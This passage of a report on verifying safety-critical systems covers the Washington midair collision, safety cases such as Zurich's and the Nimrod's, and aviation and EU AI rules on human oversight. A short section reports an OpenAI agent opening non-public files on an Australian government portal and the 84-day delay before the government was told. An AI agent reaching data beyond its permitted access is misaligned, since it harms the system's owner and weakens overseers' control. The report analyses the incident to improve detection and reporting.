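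The controller had noticed the conflict by then. He took about six seconds after the conflict alert started to speak to the helicopter, partly because he was finishing a call with another helicopter. FAA rules called for a safety alert, in which the controller gives the other aircraft's position and, if possible, an instruction such as "climb" or "turn", ending with "immediately". He did not give either crew a safety alert. He had also never told the jet's crew about the helicopter, although he had meant to come back to them.

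A safety alert might have prevented the collision. If the controller had started it 20 seconds before impact and taken five seconds to say it, and the pilots had taken another five to react, they would have had about ten seconds left for the manoeuvre.

The alert gave the controller little help in judging urgency because it looked and sounded the same for a distant conflict as for an imminent one. It was audible during 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the accident. Some of those transmissions picked up the same alert, but controllers also told investigators that alerts for aircraft on diverging paths were common.

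### Dangers that people knew about

The tower could assign a separate controller to helicopters, and it had enough staff that night to do so. Ten to fifteen minutes before the collision, the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten aircraft and considered asking to separate the positions, but then a helicopter left and he didn't ask. Ninety seconds before the collision, he was handling seven airplanes and five helicopters.

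The supervisor had the authority to separate the positions but saw no need. He had been supervising for more than two hours, and the rules that guarantee controllers a break did not apply to supervisors. The tower had stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they combined positions. The NTSB dates this change to 2023 in one passage and June 2024 in another. Without the log, a reviewer could not easily count how often one person did both jobs.

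Controllers had warned about Route 4 for more than a decade. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of the route. The FAA did not adopt the idea, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group then proposed marking the danger spots on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused because "hotspots" was a term for places on the ground.

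Controllers at Potomac, the regional approach centre, also asked unsuccessfully in 2023 for a lower hourly limit on arrivals. Their manager told investigators that nobody passed the request up to higher levels because it was "too political". The tower kept receiving aircraft too close together. After the accident, the FAA found that they were less than the agreed four miles apart about 40% of the time. Tower controllers compensated by asking some crews to circle to runway 33, as they did with flight 5342.

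The records of close calls were plentiful:

| Source | Period | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 1.5 |
| Radar tracks | January 2018 to February 2025 | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |
| TCAS records | April 2023 to March 2025 | RAs within 10 nautical miles of the airport | 15 |
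| FAA's automatic risk detection | October 2021 to December 2024 | Helicopter and airplane within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

These figures can't be added or compared directly, because each source defines a close call differently. The radar total of 348 encounters and the average of 5.6 a month correspond to 62 months of data, but the period covers 86, so some months are presumably missing.

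Before the accident, the FAA had reviewed individual cases but had not used its radar tracks to count such encounters. Its automatic system produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, the reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so a very close pass could be within the rules.

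The Army had almost no data because it did not analyse its helicopters' flight recordings and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. A count of reports would therefore have shown no hazards. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off collision-avoidance alerts (RAs) in airliners. One operator changed its procedures after finding out, which suggests that telling the others might have helped.

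### Setting a limit for near misses

Suppose that an analyst had been watching the 5.6 encounters a month. If they occur independently, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 12 or more is

$$P(N \ge 12) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{11} \frac{e^{-5.6}\,5.6^k}{k!} \approx 0.012$$

A trigger set at 12 would therefore go off by chance about once in 80 months. If the true rate doubled, it would go off in 44% of months, so the analyst would have an 83% chance of finding out within three months.

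This trigger would probably have been useless at Washington because it detects changes from the usual rate, and the usual rate there was already too high. The analyst also needs a fixed limit on encounters, set when the design is approved. If the people who approved the route had set a limit of one encounter a month within 500 feet, a rate of 5.6 would have exceeded it almost at once.

### What earlier checks could have found

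| Failure | Kind | Method that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| 75-foot gap between route and approach | Notice | Drawing both on one vertical diagram at the yearly route review |
| Altimeter error | Notice | Adding up the tolerances; comparing recorded heights with radar altimeter readings |
| No RA at low height, no alert in the helicopter | Notice | Replaying encounters on Route 4 through a model of each aircraft's equipment |
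| Separate frequencies, blocked call | Communicate | Listing who can hear whom; searching a model for lost messages |
| No safety alert to either crew | Communicate | Listening to recordings of ordinary conflict alerts; simulator tests on a busy night |
| Combined positions | Act | Comparing staffing logs with traffic; measuring workload |
| Close calls and proposals with no response | Act | Tracking each report until somebody with authority decides |

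Some failures fit two rows. The combined positions, for example, were partly a failure to notice, because the supervisor did not recognise how much traffic there was.

The route and the altimeter errors would have been the easiest to find. FAA rules required annual reviews of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not document any for the Washington chart. Half of flights were above the ceiling, so a random sample of ten tracks would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one that was too high.

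The missing safety alerts are harder to predict, because they depend on what one busy person does in a few seconds. But inspectors had seen related habits. In November 2024, they heard a controller tell airplane pilots that helicopter pilots had them in sight before the helicopter pilots had reported this. Such a shortcut causes no harm as long as the helicopter pilot sees the airplane, so an observer has to compare what controllers do with the procedure instead of waiting for a bad result.

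The close-call data look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. According to the NTSB, airports are hard to compare without a standard definition of "too close", so it is hard to say how unusual Washington's figures were. That objection doesn't apply to the working group, which had identified the right stretch of river years earlier.

### What the FAA and the Army have changed

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the collision and removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. It also cut the limit on arrivals from 36 to 26 an hour. The agency raised the limit to 30 in January 2026 after a safety assessment and an increase in tower staff, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*. In May 2026, it said controllers near congested airports no longer used visual separation between helicopters and airplanes.

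In August 2025, the Army warned Black Hawk pilots about altimeter errors in helicopters with external fuel tanks and told them to stay 50 feet below any maximum height. That margin covers only half of the 100-foot error found in the tests. The Army also ordered a one-time transponder check but had not set up regular checks by the final report. It finished its own investigation in May 2026 but did not publish it. The investigation recommended studying helicopter practices in every major city where the Army flies. Los Angeles Times' *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026) reports that this study was still under way in October.

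In its letters of 17 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army, and asked for replies within 90 days. Several would build monitoring into the system:

- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them.
- It should tell everyone involved in a near miss or an RA while the data still exist.
- Supervisors should log when they combine positions, and why.
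- The Army should analyse its helicopters' flight data, check transponders at least once a year, and check the accuracy of recorded flight data at least every 18 months.

In September, the NTSB judged the FAA's answers to 11 of its 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). One of the 11 concerns ADS-B In, which lets a cockpit receive other aircraft's positions (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*). In the NTSB's simulation, alerts based on ADS-B would have warned the jet's crew 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, but only if the helicopter had been broadcasting. An FAA official had told investigators that the agency supported an ADS-B requirement. The House and the Senate passed different safety bills, and in November they were still negotiating a compromise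 that includes one.

A reviewer can rate an answer as acceptable before the work is finished. In 2025, the NTSB gave that rating to the FAA's answer about an alternative helicopter route while the route was still only a plan.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the situation for Congress in November 2026. AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* reports the committee's finding that the FAA had not consistently used safety data to spot new hazards or checked whether its fixes worked. The committee wants a public assessment of safety and capacity before Congress allows more flights at the airport. This assessment would verify the system again in response to a change in traffic, and it should also cover the increase from 26 to 30 arrivals, which has already happened.

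### A late report from an AI company

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself) opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Detection took between 44 and 74 days, depending on the date of discovery in August, and reporting took another 10 to 40. A rule requiring the company to report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the reporting time, and the government would still have heard at least 47 days after the files were opened.

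The operator of such agents therefore needs one time limit for reviewing what the agents have accessed and another for telling the system's owner. A daily review and a 72-hour limit for telling the owner would cut the total to about four days. The owner needs to know quickly because it may hold logs that the operator cannot see, and those logs may not last 84 days.

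## Deciding whether the verification is sufficient

A regulator, a hospital's medical director, the head of a control centre or someone in a similar role must accept or reject the evidence before a work system goes into service, and again after any change that undermines the earlier result. This person has usually run none of the tests, and the evidence comes from people who want it accepted.

### Nine demands on the evidence

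| Demand | Reason | Test for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis covers people, organisation and maintenance | Maintenance removed several of Zurich's checks | Pick a recent maintenance job and look for it in the analysis |
| It assumes the loss of every alert and channel, one at a time and in plausible combinations | Checks can share a cause of failure | Pick an alert and a telephone line, and ask what happened in the trial without them |
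| Someone can detect each loss | A dead alert looks like a quiet night | Have testers switch an alert off in the simulator, then ask its user whether it works |
| Conflicting instructions have a known resolution | Two sources commanded the Tupolev's height | Ask people on each side, separately, whose instruction prevails |
| Recovery fits the time available | Steps that meet their own limits can still add up to a late correction | Add up the slowest measured times instead of the averages |
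| Models match real work | A model without errors can still describe a controller who does not exist | Compare its predictions with shifts that the modellers had not seen |
| Results trace to requirements | A good result may answer a question that nobody needed to ask | Follow three requirements to the raw data, and three results back |
| Reviewers are independent | Designers tend to see what they meant to build | Ask who chose the reviewers, who pays them and who can dismiss them |
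| Changes reopen the case | The system in use drifts away from the one that passed | Pick a recent change and ask who decided that the old evidence still held |

Four of these demands come from named sources. Clancey and colleagues argue for including the whole work system and for checking models against observed work. Leveson and Thomas build traceability into STPA, and the NRC requires independent testers for nuclear control rooms. The other five combine lessons from the accidents and tests described above, although some also have a narrower source. For example, the international rule that pilots follow a resolution advisory (RA) settles one conflict between instructions, and the demand here covers all such conflicts.

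Verifying combinations of losses is the hardest demand to meet. A centre with ten alerts and channels has 10 single losses, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and no team will run trials of all 175. Even those trials would have missed the combination on the night of the Überlingen collision, when Zurich lost four things at once. Analysts do better to start from causes, working out what would be lost during each planned job or if each power supply or network failed, and then adding one unrelated fault. The resulting list would have included Zurich's combination, in which maintenance caused three losses and the backup telephone was faulty.

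Tracing a result to a requirement also involves interpretation. Clancey and colleagues point out that people disagree about what regulations mean, so analysts can verify a simulation only against somebody's reading of them. In their example, a comparison with the centre's rules would flag every run with one controller on duty, but none would be flagged if the tolerated night-time practice were treated as the rule. The file should therefore state which reading the analysts used and who agreed to it.

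If the evidence doesn't meet a demand, the reviewer can reject the system or accept it under conditions, such as keeping two controllers at their desks whenever an alert is off. A condition depends on the person who enforces it, so it needs a named owner and a record that somebody else can inspect. Strong results elsewhere don't make up for an unmet demand; for example, a thousand successful tests of an alert don't show whether anyone would notice that it was off.

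### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The *claim* is what the applicant wants the reviewer to believe. The *evidence* consists of test results, records and analyses, and the *argument* explains why they support the claim. Clancey and colleagues quote John Rushby's view (2011) that certification should rest on such an argument, which must cover every circumstance in which the system operates, including faults in the system and bad conditions around it.

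Suppose an alert sounded in all of 1,000 laboratory tests. Those results are evidence, but the case also needs an argument for why they are relevant to a noisy control room at night. Weak cases often leave that argument out.

A good case also includes *counter-evidence*, meaning facts that count against the claim, such as failed trials, near misses and staff objections. For each item, the applicant either explains why the claim still holds or narrows it.

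### A safety case for a lost alert

Suppose that Zurich's managers had written a safety case before the maintenance of 1 July 2002, with the claim that "loss of the conflict alert will be noticed and compensated". They could have put together something like this:

| Part of the claim | Evidence they could have offered | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The controller knows that the optical alert is off | Written instructions for the job | They did not mention it explicitly, neither controller had read them, and the screen gave no sign |
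| A second person watches the traffic | Two controllers on the roster | One usually went to rest, and managers knew it |
| Another alert remains | The audible STCA | No trial had shown that a busy controller would hear it |
| Neighbouring centres can warn Zurich | A backup telephone | It was faulty, and Karlsruhe did not know that the main lines would be off |

The case in the left and middle columns is respectable, and a reviewer who saw only those columns might have approved it. Anyone who asked the night staff beforehand could have learned most of what is in the right-hand column.

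The case first fails where it depends on what the controller knew. Adding a claim that technicians would tell him would not have fixed it. Clancey and colleagues, citing the BFU, report that the technicians knew the system was degraded but did not remind the controller. The work had been planned long in advance, and they assumed that reminding him was not their responsibility. A reviewer could have found this out by asking the technicians what they intended to tell him.

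It would probably have failed again even if he had known, because somebody had to decide that one controller was no longer enough and call the other one back. According to the BFU, the remaining controller held the supervisor's authority that night, so the person who was supposed to notice that the staffing was inadequate had the least time to think about it.

A repaired case would make narrower claims, for example that the screen shows the loss within 10 seconds, that a second controller is at the desk within two minutes, and that the two controllers then find every conflict in time for a normal descent. Technicians would not be allowed to start planned work until the second controller is there. The status message could also fail, so technicians could send a test conflict to the screen at the start of each shift. The Überlingen simulation would be weak evidence that two controllers would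 find every conflict, because its modellers built the second controller to do the job properly.

Testers could check each step separately or run the whole sequence from the loss of the alert to the correction. Running the whole sequence 59 times without a failure would support a failure rate below 5%. Testing the three steps separately, with 59 successes each, takes 177 trials and supports the same limit at best. Testers would also have to assume that each step goes as well after a slow or confused start as it does alone. A controller who misunderstands the status message may also brief his colleague badly, and only a trial of the whole sequence would show this.

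### Whether safety cases improve decisions

Supporters of safety cases argue that a written argument gives reviewers specific reasoning to challenge. A checklist can show that an applicant ran a test, but not why the test matters. Safety cases also leave the burden of proof with the operator, who knows the system best. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

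Leveson disagreed in 2011, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency called *confirmation bias*. She preferred that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

Her best example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. The contractor had handed over the safety case with more than 40% of the hazards still marked "open". Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but shortened and renamed "risk cases".

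The Nimrod shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not how often this happens or whether a different method would have done better with the same people. The evidence in favour of safety cases is no stronger. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out evidence and counter-evidence for seven claimed benefits. Such interviews can show that practitioners find the method useful, but showing that it prevents accidents would require comparing similar systems approved with and without safety cases.

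Some proposed methods attach a number to a reviewer's confidence in a case. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined a dozen of them and found that each could give implausible results, so a reviewer should not accept "97% confidence in the argument" as a finding.

Psychology offers better guidance on reducing the bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people with strong views on the death penalty to judge two studies of it with opposite results. Telling them to be fair made little difference, but their bias fell when they were asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. A reviewer can similarly ask whether the applicant would have dismissed a simulator trial as unrealistic if the crew had passed it. The applicant could also pay a second team to write the case against approval. Neither measure has been shown to affect accident rates, but both cost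 little compared with the tests.

### The American rule on crew error

The US regulation 14 CFR 25.1302 has been part of the standards for airliners since 2013. Applicants must show that flight deck equipment, individually and in combination, lets trained pilots do their tasks safely. The equipment must behave predictably and allow the crew to intervene. It must also, as far as practicable, help pilots manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The rule excludes lapses in manual flying skill and errors due to malice, recklessness or duress.

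The words "in combination" are valuable because they require an applicant to look beyond one display at a time. But the rule covers only installed equipment that the crew uses from their seats. It doesn't cover a controller's radio instructions, so TCAS could satisfy the rule and still contradict them. The FAA's guidance allows several kinds of evidence, from design descriptions to simulator evaluations and flight tests, so an applicant doesn't always have to run trials with pilots.

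### EASA's proposals on AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules for AI in aviation. Its November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. A second proposal will connect these to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, so they are not yet binding.

EASA would classify AI systems by how much authority they have and require more evidence where the danger is greater. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. Systems could not keep learning during operation, and any new version of a model would go through a documented change process. This last rule would make it much easier to know when a change means the case must be reassessed.

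EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that they should ask whether the human's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is the right question, but the paper sets no threshold for a sufficient answer, so an applicant could respond with a job description or with 59 trials. EASA also appears to treat over-reliance on AI as a practical matter, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the topic moving from the ethics assessment to human factors.

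According to the paper, a software tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This also applies to tools used for verification, so if a language model writes the links between requirements and test results, either a person has to check every link or the verifiers have to test the tool.

EASA (2026) also released draft guidance in June on "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. According to a head of pilot training quoted by Halldale, people can override such a system at level 3A but not at level 3B. A safety case for level 3B therefore cannot rely on an operator's intervention.

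The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers in safety-critical work and objects to giving AI even limited operational authority. The history of TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that isn't AI, suggests that such a rule can be too simple. Its instructions now take priority over a controller's, because when a collision may be half a minute away, a clear priority is safer than debating which instruction to follow.

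### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy.

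This list covers most of the chain from noticing to acting, but it contains no time limit or error rate, and a system can have an override button that nobody can press in time. Other articles require testing, and the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A strict regulator could read these articles together as requiring trials with real operators, but Article 14 does not explicitly require them.

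The amended dates are now law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes Article 113 of the Act, so that the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, apply as follows:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

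The regulation's preamble attributes the problem partly to late technical standards. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft. Under the amended aviation law, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, and EASA's proposals are part of that process.

Under the regulation, a system already on the market before the new dates generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Halving the staff who oversee a system would not change its design, but it could invalidate the verification evidence. The preamble also ties a "safety function" to the provider's intended purpose and excludes systems meant solely for convenience or efficiency. If a hospital buys software to sort its patient lists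 and nurses come to rely on it to find the sickest patients, they are using it as a safety check, but the law may not treat it as one.

### Whether "a human can intervene" should count without a test

Many safety arguments ultimately rely on a person who can take over. Wang and Pinto write that safety analysis has traditionally considered operators only as a way to reduce the machine's dangers, although operators fail too.

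Regulators have reasons to give untested operators some credit. People prevent accidents in ways that no designer planned, as the Delta captain did at Boston when he kept watching an aircraft that had stopped on its take-off run. A simulator cannot reproduce every such situation, and some are too rare or too dangerous to stage. If regulators gave no credit without a trial, manufacturers might also decide that the operator was not worth keeping.

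Successful rescues do not show how often people fail to intervene. In Tempe, the operator had a steering wheel and a brake pedal but was looking down. Assuming that people will respond promptly can also lead to looser requirements, as it did for MCAS on the 737 MAX. Assuming that an operator will catch 99% of failures cuts the calculated risk a hundredfold, but supporting that figure takes 299 trials in which the operator catches every failure.

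The law scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. He wants agencies to produce evidence that the oversight works before they rely on it. Drawing on So Young Kim's 2011 dissertation, Clancey and colleagues describe a related problem in which a person remains responsible for what the automation does but lacks the means to judge and override it.

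Most objections to testing concern its cost, which can depend on how much the applicant relies on the operator to reduce risk. If the operator is an extra precaution and has no effect on the calculated risk, the applicant needs to provide little proof. If the operator's presence justifies a weaker alert, a lower hazard class or a smaller crew, the applicant should show with representative operators that they notice and act in time. If no realistic trial is possible, the reviewer can assume the operator contributes nothing and check whether the remaining safeguards are sufficient.
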